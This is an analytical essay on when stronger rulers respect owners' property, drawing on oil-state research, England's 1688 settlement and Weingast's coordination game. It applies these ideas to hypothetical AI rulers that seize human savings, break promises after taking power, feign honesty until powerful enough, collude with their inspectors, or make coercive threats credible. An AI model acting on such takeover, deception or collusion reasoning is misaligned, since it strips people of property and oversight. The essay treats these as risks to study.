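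The same problem appears if we value the asset directly. If a ruler discounts the future at a rate i, an asset that yields y a year for ever is worth y/i to him. A tax on the yield at a rate t is worth t·y/i, so seizing the asset gains him the rest, (1 − t)·y/i. Suppose a mine yields 100 a year and the tax is 40 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the mine is worth 2,000 and the tax 800, so seizure gains him 1,200. For a more patient ruler with a discount rate of 1 percent, the mine is worth 10,000 and the tax 4,000, so seizure gains him 6,000.

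Patience alone therefore never protects an existing asset, and in this example it makes seizure more tempting. Olson's far-sighted ruler spares an orchard because seizing it would lead other owners to plant fewer trees, which would reduce his future tax revenue.

The new investment has to be fairly large. Suppose that each year owners would create new assets yielding n a year, and that after a seizure nobody would create any. The tax on one year's additions is worth t·n/i when the owners make them, so the tax on all future additions is worth t·n/i² today. This at least matches the gain from seizure when

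n ≥ i · y · (1 − t)/t

With the mine's figures and an interest rate of 5 percent, n must be at least 7.5, so owners would have to add new assets each year equal to at least 7.5 percent of what they already have. At 1 percent interest, 1.5 percent would be enough. A ruler's patience helps owners only if there is investment for him to scare away, because a patient ruler cares more about losing it.

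### What human owners could still withhold

A farmer who plants an orchard contributes labour and knowledge, while a rentier mostly contributes savings. Suppose the retired teacher receives 100 in dividends from her shares, spends 70 and reinvests 30. Her 30 counts as new investment, but it came from the machines and would be available without her. An AI that took the shares could reinvest the whole 100, so seizure might even raise investment.

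The n in the formula therefore covers only investment that the ruler could not make with the income it had seized. Human owners might supply some if they noticed opportunities that AIs missed, or if they had hidden wealth that AIs couldn't find. Neither source is likely to be large when AIs run the factories and keep the registers. A seizure could also frighten other AIs that own property into investing less, but then humans would be protected by the ruler's need for those AIs' investment, not for their own.

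Owners could instead threaten to destroy their property. In the example with 5 percent interest, the intact mine is worth 2,000 to the ruler and the tax on it is worth 800, so he leaves it alone if he thinks the chance of losing it in a seizure is above 60 percent. In general, the chance must exceed 1 − t, so a lightly taxed owner needs a more reliable threat than a heavily taxed one.

The teacher could burn down her house, but she can't destroy her shares or her bond, which are entries in registers that AIs keep. The owner of an automated mine couldn't easily wreck it either if the machines and guards obey someone else. Her threat to do so would also lack credibility, because once the ruler has seized the mine, wrecking it gains her nothing, and the ruler can offer her a small pension not to. She could make the threat credible by installing a device that destroys the mine automatically,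 but a ruler with a monopoly of force would regard the device as a weapon and look for it first.

Threatening to move assets elsewhere is more promising, provided there are several rulers. Miners who flee take their skills with them, but rentiers can take only assets, and many of these, such as land and mines, can't be moved. Gold and computer chips can be. A share certificate is also easy to move, but whoever controls the factory's location decides whether to honour it.

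The owner of a seized mine can't move it out of the ruler's reach, so the deterrent is that other owners will move their property. This works much better against a ruler who takes property piece by piece than against one who takes everything movable on the same day. It also depends on a rival letting newcomers keep what they bring. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. A rival that hoped to attract more capital would also have a reason to treat the first arrivals well, at least while there was capital left to attract.

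He also considers an AI that wants nothing people have but harms them incidentally, for instance by polluting. People could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more to stop worse harm. But an AI strong enough to ignore their complaints could also seize the payment. People could instead offer future work, which the AI couldn't seize in advance, but human work is worth little in the world of the retired teacher.

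### States that live on oil

Some human rulers already get most of their money from something other than their subjects' work, usually oil. Oil yields a large rent, which is income above what it costs to keep a resource in use. If a barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $60, the rent is $50, and very few workers are needed to produce it.

Political scientists call countries that depend on such income rentier states. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with money from abroad doesn't have to tax its citizens, which makes it more independent of them and better able to bribe or coerce its opponents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old slogan.

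The best-studied prediction is that oil keeps dictators in power, and *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) finds strong evidence for it. A pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Ross notes that since 1960 no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become democratic. He also finds that oil increases corruption and helps trigger violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries.

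Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most of this research compared different countries, which may differ in many ways besides oil. They built long historical datasets to follow each country over time. They found that countries that came to depend more on natural resources did not become less democratic, and that their moves away from dictatorship were no less complete.

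In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data, which by then reached back to 1800, and found that each side was right about a different period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries with less than $100 of oil income per person became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with more. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high for countries below it as for those above it.

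The measured effect was fairly small and depended on the year it was assumed to begin. Assuming a 1980 start, a rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points assuming a 1984 start. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they are averages that include democracies, while other studies suggest that oil hinders democracy only in countries that are already autocratic.

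They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil outside the West. Then almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized the companies' assets, and others forced the companies to accept worse contracts. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

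These seizures are better evidence about property than the democracy scores are. The companies owned wells and pipelines that someone else could operate. Government revenues grew dramatically after the takeovers, partly because oil prices soared. But even a far-sighted government could profit from a seizure, because most of the companies' value lay in assets already in the ground, as in the calculation for the mine.

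Smith and Waldner doubt that oil has any general effect on democracy. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, Middle Eastern ones have remained firmly autocratic, and the record in Africa and Southeast Asia has been mixed. They think the supposed curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small Gulf principalities distort the results through survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. After correcting for this bias, they find no evidence of a curse, and in some places oil may have helped new democracies survive. Findings on economic growth are also divided. A 2016 review of the research, summarised in the encyclopedia article *Resource curse*, found that about 40 percent of papers reported harm, 40 percent no effect and 20 percent a benefit.

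None of this evidence directly measures how safe citizens' property is in an oil state. Oil rulers also still need human soldiers and officials, so even a direct measure would not show what a ruler would do if he needed nobody.

### The Intelligence Curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the argument about oil to AI. It claims that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by income taxes builds schools and courts because educated people with secure property earn more, and so pay more tax. If AI can do all the work more cheaply, schools no longer pay for themselves.

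They think the incentive to neglect people would be stronger than in an oil state. Oil runs out, so even a Saudi king has reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers whom oil rulers still need. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 percent.

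*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that a state living from the profits of AI would rely less on its citizens' skills, and that this could remove one of the main drivers of democracy. *Position* (2026) urges governments to pass a tax on AI, charged by the token (a small chunk of text that models read or write), before they lose their reason to help people. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with Oman's record.

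*The Intelligence Curse* itself includes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each was ruled by one autocrat for decades, and both later received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler needed his subjects' work, but Oman's chose to spend on them anyway. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in oil states share the wealth when they fear revolt.

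Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for every citizen. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine want democracies to strengthen their own institutions before AI replaces most labour, and to develop AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. They don't expect fear of revolt to protect people for long, because a ruler can return to repression and AI would make revolts easier to detect and defeat.

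After *The Intelligence Curse* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader rejected the standard story about resources. He argued that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. He also thought that AI able to do every job would be dangerous enough to make unemployment a minor worry. The writers replied that they expected AI to keep improving and also took that danger seriously. They added that if AI doesn't kill everyone first, people will still have to deal with rulers who don't need them.

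Another reader thought they put too much weight on slow economic pressures, and that humanity was more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. The oil evidence gives this objection some support, since Andersen and Ross estimated a shift of only a few points in five years. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks, and that a normally slow process could happen quickly if technology changed fast enough.

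The essays are mainly about people who work for a living. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that the owners of land, energy and computers will do well, and that landlords will make more money than ever. This assumes that courts and police will keep enforcing the landlords' claims, which is reasonable as long as the rulers are humans who hold much of their own wealth in land and shares. Under AI rulers, a human landlord would be much like the foreign oil companies in 1970, owning something valuable that a stronger party could run without him.

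## How a ruler gains by being bound: credible commitment and England after 1688

An owner would be safe from a stronger party that was unable to take her property, even if that party could run it without her. Rulers have sometimes accepted limits on their power to take property, and North and Weingast argue that they can gain by doing so.

### Why a king might want his hands tied

The merchant who lent a king 100 coins and expected 110 back could rely on him to repay in peacetime. In wartime the king gained more by defaulting, because he could keep 140 and the prospect of future loans was worth only 125 to him.

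The merchant anticipates this. Suppose he expects war in one year out of five, and no repayment in those years. To earn his usual 10 on average, he must charge 137.5 for each 100 he lends, because 80 percent of 137.5 is 110. That leaves the king only 2.5 in a peaceful year. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying until the first war and then keeping the 140 is worth about 99 to the king, less than the 140 he gets by defaulting at once. Since charging more doesn't prevent default, the merchant stops lending.

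If the king could bind himself to pay in wartime too, the merchant would go back to lending at 110. The king would keep 30 a year, worth 300 to him, instead of getting no loans.

The constraint doesn't have to be very strong. In wartime the king gains only 15 more by defaulting than by paying, so he will pay if something else, such as a risk of losing his throne, reduces his payoff from defaulting by at least 15. North and Weingast therefore see institutions as a complement to reputation that matters most in the years when reputation alone would fail.

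North and Weingast describe two ways for a ruler to make his promises believable. He can behave responsibly until people expect it of him, or he can submit to rules that prevent him from breaking his word. They find that the first has very seldom worked, mostly because rulers eventually run short of money. A good record also protects lenders only while the ruler needs them. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews, and Philip IV of France that of the Templars, once other funds were available. Rules can fail too, because a ruler can ignore a written rule unless keeping it is in his interest.

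### The Stuarts' broken promises

James I, the first Stuart king of England, came to the throne in 1603 and inherited large debts from Elizabeth I's war with Spain. People expected a king to pay for the government out of his own income, much of it from Crown lands, and to ask Parliament for taxes mainly in emergencies such as wars. That income was too small. In 1617 the Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. It covered its shortfalls by selling land, which reduced its later income, and it sold the last of the land under Charles I.

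The Crown also borrowed, usually by threat. In 1617 James raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years and did not get their principal back until 1628. When the Crown demanded another loan in 1626, it imprisoned some of the leading refusers.

People who bought titles from the Crown also did badly. James sold the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, but he then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The Stuarts also sold monopolies over trades that people already worked in, such as making soap and starch. North and Weingast consider this worse than a 100 percent tax on profits, because a soap-maker who lost his trade also lost what he had invested in it. In 1640 the government seized £130,000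 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

The law was often against the king, but he could usually evade it. He issued proclamations, sent disputes to courts he controlled, such as the Star Chamber, and dismissed judges who ruled against him.

Parliament defeated Charles I in a civil war and had him executed in 1649. His son Charles II returned as king in 1660, and in 1672 he stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns that elected members of Parliament. Those towns then elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the party that opposed the king. James II then turned on his own supporters, who joined his opponents in 1688 to remove him. Parliament gave the crown to his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange.

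### The settlement and why it held

In North and Weingast's account, Parliament then took lasting control of the king's money. He could not raise a tax or change the terms of a loan without its consent, and it gained the right to audit his spending. Judges kept their posts as long as they behaved well, so he could no longer dismiss them for ruling against him.

Parliament also began to earmark a particular new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan, so the king did not decide each year whether to pay. In 1698 it added a reserve fund for loans whose tax brought in too little.

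When the government wanted to borrow £1.2 million in 1694, it let the lenders form a company, the Bank of England. Investors took up the whole loan within two weeks. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the king would have lost the institution through which he borrowed.

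North and Weingast give two main reasons why William kept to these rules. The English had removed two kings in forty years, and the settlement described the conduct that might cost another king his throne. Parliament also gave William enough tax revenue to govern, which left him less reason to seize wealth and let him fight the war against France that he badly wanted.

Members of Parliament were no more principled than the king, so they might have taken property themselves. But anyone who wanted a favour at other people's expense now needed both the Crown and Parliament to agree, and independent courts could still rule against it. In 1641 Parliament had also abolished the institutions the Crown used to interfere, and many groups would have opposed rebuilding them. The merchants who backed the Whigs mostly wanted the state to leave their businesses alone.

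In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 percent of national income, and could borrow only small sums for short periods at rates between 6 and 30 percent. By 1697 it owed £16.7 million, about 40 percent of national income. It paid 14 percent on its first large long-term loan in 1693, and the rate then fell. The table uses North and Weingast's figures.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on a new long-term loan |
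|---|---|---|
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1710 | £21.4 million | 6.25% (in 1707) |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (in 1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (in 1731) |
| 1740 | £47.4 million | 3% (in 1739) |

Lenders usually charge more when a borrower wants much more money, so North and Weingast infer from the lower rates that these lenders had come to trust the government. The government did not cheat them through inflation either, since prices were slightly lower in 1750 than in 1688. Private finance also grew. Trade in one class of securities rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million by the early 1710s.

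### Whether lenders noticed 1688

The fall in British interest rates is less impressive when compared with rates elsewhere. Sussman and Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and that they moved with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. The paper concludes that institutional reforms do not lower a government's borrowing costs in the short run.

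Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used the account books of the Corporation of London, which governed the City, to trace the interest rates it paid individual lenders before the Revolution, from 1638 to 1683. Those rates fell along with Amsterdam's and briefly reached 4 percent in 1680. After 1688, English and Dutch rates diverged again until the 1730s.

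The Revolution therefore probably did not start the fall. But Sussman points out that the Corporation could borrow more cheaply than the king because lenders trusted it more. This fits North and Weingast's premise that lenders could put little trust in the king's own promises.

Gregory Clark, an economic historian, looked for an effect of 1688 on private property. If owners had feared the Stuarts, they would have wanted a higher return on land and houses to compensate for the risk, and that return should have dropped after 1688. Clark studied assets that charities held between 1540 and 1837 and found no drop. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that a king who needed money would probably have targeted others before charities. Politics mattered much more to someone who wanted to build a toll road or make a river navigable, because the right to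 do so came from the Crown or Parliament. Cox cites figures by Dan Bogart showing that investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers between 1695 and 1709 as they had between 1604 and 1688.

Cox also thinks that interest rates are a poor measure of trust, because a higher rate gives the borrower more reason to default. That is why the merchant could not save his loan by charging 137.5. Careful lenders therefore limit how much they lend and for how long, and when they trust a borrower more, they mostly lend more. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 but had £29.6 million by 1715. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that lenders had rationed credit to the Stuarts and dismiss the evidence on interest rates altogether.

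I would expect a war to increase borrowing whatever lenders thought of the constitution.

Cox partly answers that objection. In 1699 and 1700, when the country was at peace, Parliament authorised loans worth 46 percent of the Crown's yearly income, compared with about 5 percent under Charles II and James II.

### A veto protects the people who hold it

North and Weingast think promises become safer when more bodies have to agree before anyone can break them. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that it also matters who controls those bodies. After 1688, landowners held most of the seats in both houses of Parliament. They could have gained by defaulting on the government's debt and cutting the land tax that helped service it, and a second house full of landowners would not have stopped them. In France in 1715, reformers proposed limiting the monarchy so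 that it could repudiate its debts.

The government's creditors were a small minority in England too. Bankers and other "monied men" made up only 10 to 15 percent of the House of Commons. Stasavage thinks they were safe because they belonged to the Whig party. Whig landowners wanted religious toleration and a war against France, and they supported the creditors on debt in return for votes on those issues. When the Whigs held the Commons between 1708 and 1710, they even voted to raise the tax on land.

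The Tory landslide of 1710 came close to testing the argument, because it changed the government without changing the constitution. Shares in the Bank of England fell 20 percent between July and early November. The government had to pay higher interest on long-term loans, and in 1711 it forced its creditors to exchange navy debts that it was struggling to service for shares in the new South Sea Company. Interest rates fell again after the Whigs returned to power in 1715.

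Stasavage estimates that between 1690 and 1730, full Whig control of Parliament was associated with interest rates about two percentage points lower than full Tory control. His estimate adjusts for inflation and the amount borrowed, but it is based on few loans, and the Whigs regained power after peace had returned, which may explain part of the difference.

He also explains why the Bank was so useful to creditors. If revenue falls short, any one body can cause a default by refusing to raise taxes or cut spending, so creditors would need to control all of them to prevent it. But more and more of the government's money passed through the Bank, which could withhold it after a default. Creditors then needed to control only one body, because that was enough to block any law revoking the Bank's privileges.

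Cox goes further and says that nobody could veto a default. When the tax behind a loan brought in too little, avoiding default required a new tax, so either the king or Parliament could cause a default by doing nothing. In his view, Parliament gained a veto over new borrowing, which kept the king from running up debts and then daring Parliament not to pay them.

### New rules or a new balance of power

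Some critics doubt that the settlement changed much law. In *Design and evolution in institutional development*, Murrell (2017) found that nine of the fifteen measures in the Bill of Rights of 1689 were not new and three were small extensions of existing law. Across the Bill and the Act of Settlement of 1701, he found only one clause that was new, lasted, and had a strong bearing on economic promises. It protected judges from dismissal and took effect only in 1714, and English rulers had already appointed judges on those terms in 57 of the 70 years before the Act. Murrell also searched 50 series of social and economic data for sudden changes and found nothing distinctive about 1688.

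Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, argues that wealthy people's property in England had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century, and that a bigger obstacle to growth was family settlements, which often prevented landowners from selling or mortgaging their estates. He connects 1688 to later growth through the wars that followed it, which pushed the state to build a modern system of taxes and debt. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, also reject the idea that secure property suddenly emerged in 1688.

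Pincus and Robinson accept that few rules changed but regard the Revolution as a turning point, because actual power moved to Parliament. After 1689 Parliament met every year, for an average of 112 days, almost twice as long as before, though nothing in the settlement required annual meetings. William liked royal power as much as any Stuart, but he wanted above all to stop Louis XIV of France, and only the Whigs were willing to pay for that war. He agreed to abolish a hearth tax that had brought James II £200,000 a year, and he accepted customs revenue for four years, though he had wanted it for life.

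Cox replies that important rules did change and that both sides of the debate overlooked them. Parliament began granting taxes for short periods, so the king regularly faced a date when he would lose a large part of his income. To measure this, Cox took the revenue that Parliament could end, discounted it for the time left before the king would lose it, and divided it by his total revenue. Suppose a king has revenue of 100 and could lose 20 of it in five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the threat amounts to about 12 percent of his revenue. Cox's figure is 7 percent for James II and 69 percent for William.

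Short grants also gave Parliament a practical way to punish bad decisions. Deposing a king is dangerous, and cutting off his money during a war could lose it. Parliament found that it could instead force out the minister responsible, since the king would usually rather lose a minister than his taxes. Cox therefore thinks the threat of deposition mattered much less than North and Weingast suppose.

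The critics have seriously weakened the claim that 1688 made private property safe. The narrower claim about public debt holds up better, because it is hard to see why lenders would have advanced sixteen times as much unless they expected the government to repay them. Whether law or power made the difference, Parliament could hold William to his promises because he kept needing money that only Parliament could grant.

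### What AI rulers would need a promise to buy

A coalition of AIs that kept the registers could take most human savings without borrowing them. It would need people to trust its promises only to get things they could hide or refuse to give, such as a secret store of computer chips or careful work that nobody can extract by threats. These things would probably be worth little to the coalition.

Humans have much more to offer before the AIs take power, because they can still agree to hand it over peacefully. Suppose control of the economy is worth 100 to the AIs. If they tried to seize it by force, they would have a 60 percent chance of success and would lose 10 in the fighting, win or lose, so the attempt is worth 50 to them. If humans instead handed over control in return for keeping property worth 20, the AIs would get 80. The AIs would prefer this deal, and humans may prefer it to a war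 they would probably lose.

Once the AIs are in charge, though, honouring the deal lowers their payoff by 20 and brings them nothing in return. Humans can foresee this and may refuse to hand over control, leaving the AIs with only an attempt to take it, which is worth 50. Like the king, the AIs would therefore gain from being unable to break their promise, since humans could then accept the deal and the AIs would get 80.

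AI rulers also have less reason than the king to keep the promise voluntarily. He would want another loan the next year, but humans can hand over control only once. A reputation for honesty might still matter among the AIs, if breaking a promise to humans made other AIs trust them less.

Humans could try to copy Parliament and hand over power in short grants. For example, they might license AIs to run the power grid for one year at a time and renew the licence only if property had stayed safe. The AIs would then have a reason to respect property as long as humans could take the grid back. But if people forget how to run it, or the AIs use each year to gain control of something else, humans will eventually be unable to refuse a renewal, and the licence will no longer restrain the AIs.

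### Punishment and vetoes under AI rule

Charles I had no standing army when the civil war began, and North and Weingast think the opposition would probably have lost if he had. AI rulers would have one by definition, so humans could not depose them. Humans might ask for a milder punishment, such as replacing the AI that ran a dishonest land register, but Parliament could get ministers dismissed only because it could also withhold taxes. Other AIs might be strong enough to punish a breach, but they would need a reason to do so on behalf of humans.

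AI rulers might leave humans a parliament with a legal veto over changes to property law. The veto would protect property only if the rulers needed the parliament's consent to get what they wanted, as William did because he depended on Parliament for taxes. A ruler can also keep a parliament but choose who sits in it, as James II's new town charters show. AIs that ran elections or supplied most of the news would have easier ways to do the same.

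Engineers could build a veto into the land register. The retired teacher would hold a secret digital key, and the register would reject any transfer of her house that she had not signed with it. Even a very capable AI might be unable to forge her signature. But the register protects her only if the guards who remove intruders follow it. The rulers could open a new register, list someone else as the owner and tell the guards to follow that one.

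Her bond and shares would be even harder to protect, for the reason Cox gives about defaults. A veto lets her block a change, but it can't make the treasury pay interest or the firm pay dividends.

Giving power to a council of many AIs, each with a veto, would not do much to protect human property. The AIs could agree to divide it up, just as landowners in the two houses of Parliament could have agreed to default on the bankers. The bankers escaped default because the Whigs wanted their votes. Humans would need some faction of AIs to want something from them for a long time, such as support in disputes with other AIs.

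### Programs that cannot break a promise

An AI is a computer program, and other parties may be able to inspect it before dealing with it, whereas a king cannot show lenders what he will decide in the next war. Suppose the king can borrow only once, so he would normally default. If he were a program with an instruction to repay 110 to anyone who lent him 100, the merchant could read the instruction and lend safely, even though the king would have no future loans to lose by defaulting.

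Two programs that can read each other's code can also make conditional commitments. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such arrangements in 2004 and called them program equilibria. In the simplest example, each program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Two copies will then cooperate even if they meet only once. Neither owner can gain by submitting a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the different code and would not cooperate.

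Researchers have begun to study this with language models. In the 2025 paper *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs for games in which players can see each other's code. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

Those programs were much easier to read than the models that wrote them. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and a lender couldn't tell from any one of them whether the model would repay a loan. Even with readable code, she would have to know that it was the code in use, that nobody would change it later, and that the borrower had no second program elsewhere that could be used to rob her.

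If two AIs cannot read each other well enough to trust each other's promises, they could build a third system to enforce their agreements. Both would check its design and give it enough power to punish whichever of them cheated. It might not need weapons. The Bank of England had no soldiers, but it could withhold money from the government. An enforcement agent could similarly cut the electricity to a chip factory when a treasury missed an interest payment.

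The two sides would have to hand over power at the same moment, or the slower one could keep its share and overpower the other. An enforcer able to punish every AI would also be a new ruler, so its builders would need to get the design right before switching it on. It would enforce whatever agreement its builders had written, and if humans had no part in writing that agreement, it might be a plan to divide up what humans own.

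Developers could instead train AIs to value keeping promises or respecting property for its own sake. If this worked, it would protect people who had nothing to offer and no way to punish anyone. But developers can reward only the behaviour they observe. An AI that values honesty and one that only wants to appear honest may behave identically until the second has enough power to stop pretending.

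AI rulers would also have successors, which they would probably train or design themselves, and the promise would have to survive every replacement. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of passing it on intact, it would have only about a 36 percent chance of lasting through twenty generations. The trained value would also have to cover subtler kinds of expropriation, such as issuing new shares until the old ones are worthless.

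*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists commitment problems among seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky. Better means of commitment could also create dangers, because an AI could use them to make its threats credible as well as its promises. If it made itself unable to spare the teacher's house unless she signed over her shares, she would probably sign, because she would know the threat was real.

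### Who could check the promise

Humans would have to check any such promise before they gave up power, since finding a flaw afterwards would not help them. They could do some of the checking themselves without being as clever as the AI. Suppose an AI writes a mathematical proof that a land register will never transfer a house without the owner's signature. The proof might be too long for a person to follow, but a small checking program could confirm every step, and people could read and test that program.

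This works for a register because programmers can state its rules exactly. Nobody knows how to define "respects human property" as precisely, or how to prove that a large language model acting in the world does so. A proof about software also doesn't rule out tampering with the machine that runs it.

For everything else, humans would need help from other AIs. One AI might be able to examine another's internal workings, or test copies of it in thousands of invented situations where it could steal and get away with it. People alone could not do this nearly as fast. But they would have to trust the inspector, which could be mistaken or working with the AI it inspected.

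Using several inspectors from different developers, and rewarding any that exposed a fault, would make collusion harder. This arrangement would work best while humans still controlled the rewards. Under AI rule, the inspectors' pay would come from the property whose safety was in doubt, and the rulers could offer them more to keep quiet.

Most people who lent to the English government in the 1690s could not audit it either. They relied partly on the Bank of England, whose shareholders stood to lose their own money if the government defaulted. An AI that owned the same government bonds as the teacher would have a similar reason to watch the treasury. This would protect her only if the treasury could not default on her while still paying the AI.

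## Who defends a victim of the ruler

If the treasury could keep paying its AI bondholders and default only on the retired teacher, nobody else would lose money or have an obvious reason to object. Human rulers have often picked their victims this way. In the 1680s, for example, the Stuarts attacked the Whigs before turning on their own supporters.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to govern. The groups can therefore stop him only by acting together, and he can try to buy one group's support with money he takes from the other.

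### One ruler and two groups

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, use a version of Weingast's game in which groups A and B each have 8 if the ruler leaves them alone. When he robs a group, it loses 6, but he gains only 3 because the rest is wasted. If he robs just one group, he gives 1 of those 3 to the other. A group loses 1 by resisting, whether or not the resistance works, and it works only if both groups resist.

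| What the groups do | Ruler robs A and pays B | Ruler robs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | A 2, B 9 | A 2, B 2 |
| Only A resists | A 1, B 9 | A 1, B 2 |
| Only B resists | A 2, B 8 | A 2, B 1 |
| Both resist | A 7, B 7 | A 7, B 7 |

When the ruler robs A and pays B, B does better by staying quiet whatever A does. B's payoff is 9 instead of 8 if A gives in, and 9 instead of 7 if A resists. A can see that B will stay quiet, and resisting alone would reduce A's payoff from 2 to 1, so A gives in. The ruler ends up 2 better off than if he had left both groups alone.

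Robbing both groups would bring the ruler 6, but it is riskier because each group would then resist if it expected the other to. If both resisted, each would get 7 instead of 2.

If the game is played only once, it has three equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. The ruler robs A, robs B, or robs both and neither group trusts the other to resist. Leaving everyone alone is not an equilibrium, because the ruler can always do better by robbing one group and paying the other.

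Repetition makes restraint possible. Weingast's groups can adopt the rule that each will resist any robbery, including a robbery of the other, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever fails to resist, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both of them from then on. Now B has to compare 7 this year and 8 in every later year with 9 this year and 2 in every later year. If δ is its discount factor, B resists when

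7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which works out as δ ≥ 1/4. At a discount factor of 0.9, helping A is worth 79 to B and taking the bribe is worth 27. The ruler knows that both groups would resist, so he robs neither, and they never have to carry out the threat.

But the ruler robbing A every year is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient everyone is. If A has learned to expect no help, it gives in each time, so B would be resisting alone and would get 8 instead of 9. B also prefers this equilibrium to an honest ruler, under whom it would get only 8 a year. Only A wants a change, and it needs B's help to bring one about.

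A could try to outbid the ruler for B's support. The ruler can pay B at most 3 a year out of what he takes, while A loses 6 a year and so could offer more. But B would have to believe that A would keep paying once the danger had passed, and the king's lenders had the same doubt about him. A can outbid the ruler only because some of what A loses is destroyed when the ruler takes it. If the ruler could take all 6 without destroying any, he could match almost any offer A could afford, and AIs that already ran the mines and kept the registers would waste very little.

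### What a constitution adds

The groups may not agree on what counts as robbery. Landowners may regard a new land tax as theft, while merchants think it overdue. If each group resists only when it believes its own rights have been violated, the ruler can find measures that one group resents and the other approves of. Weingast thinks the groups are unlikely to settle such differences on their own, because each would prefer a different limit on the ruler.

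A constitution can solve this problem by giving them a focal point, which is a rule that people follow because each expects the others to follow it. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station for the same reason. The station doesn't have to be the best place to meet, as long as they both think of it.

In Weingast's theory, a written limit works in the same way. It has no force of its own, but when the ruler crosses it, each group has reason to expect the other to resist. Limits therefore work better when anyone can check whether the ruler has broken them. Everyone can see whether a king has raised a tax without Parliament's consent, but people could argue for years about whether a tax is reasonable.

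The limit must also be worth defending. Marletta argues in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* that a constitution stops coordinating people once they think they no longer benefit from complying with it.

### Would people really help?

Cason and Mui tested the game on students, who played for money in groups of three. One was the leader, and the other two were followers who could resist. The instructions used neutral words and did not mention rulers or robbery. In some sessions the computer formed new groups every round, and in others the same three people stayed together for up to 50 rounds. In half of the versions the followers could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, but they did not have to do what they said.

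The table shows how often leaders robbed one follower and paid the other in the later part of the sessions.

| | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | Under 45% |

Repetition helped less than Weingast's theory might suggest. When groups stayed together for eight rounds, leaders still robbed someone 79.8 percent of the time. When a die decided after each round whether the group would continue, they did so 87.9 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the result for strangers.

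Cason and Mui think this is because leaders can also remember. A leader can threaten to make the paid follower the next victim if she helps the current one. They looked at 22 eight-round games in which the paid follower had resisted in the first round but the leader kept robbing people. In 18 of them, the leader targeted that follower next.

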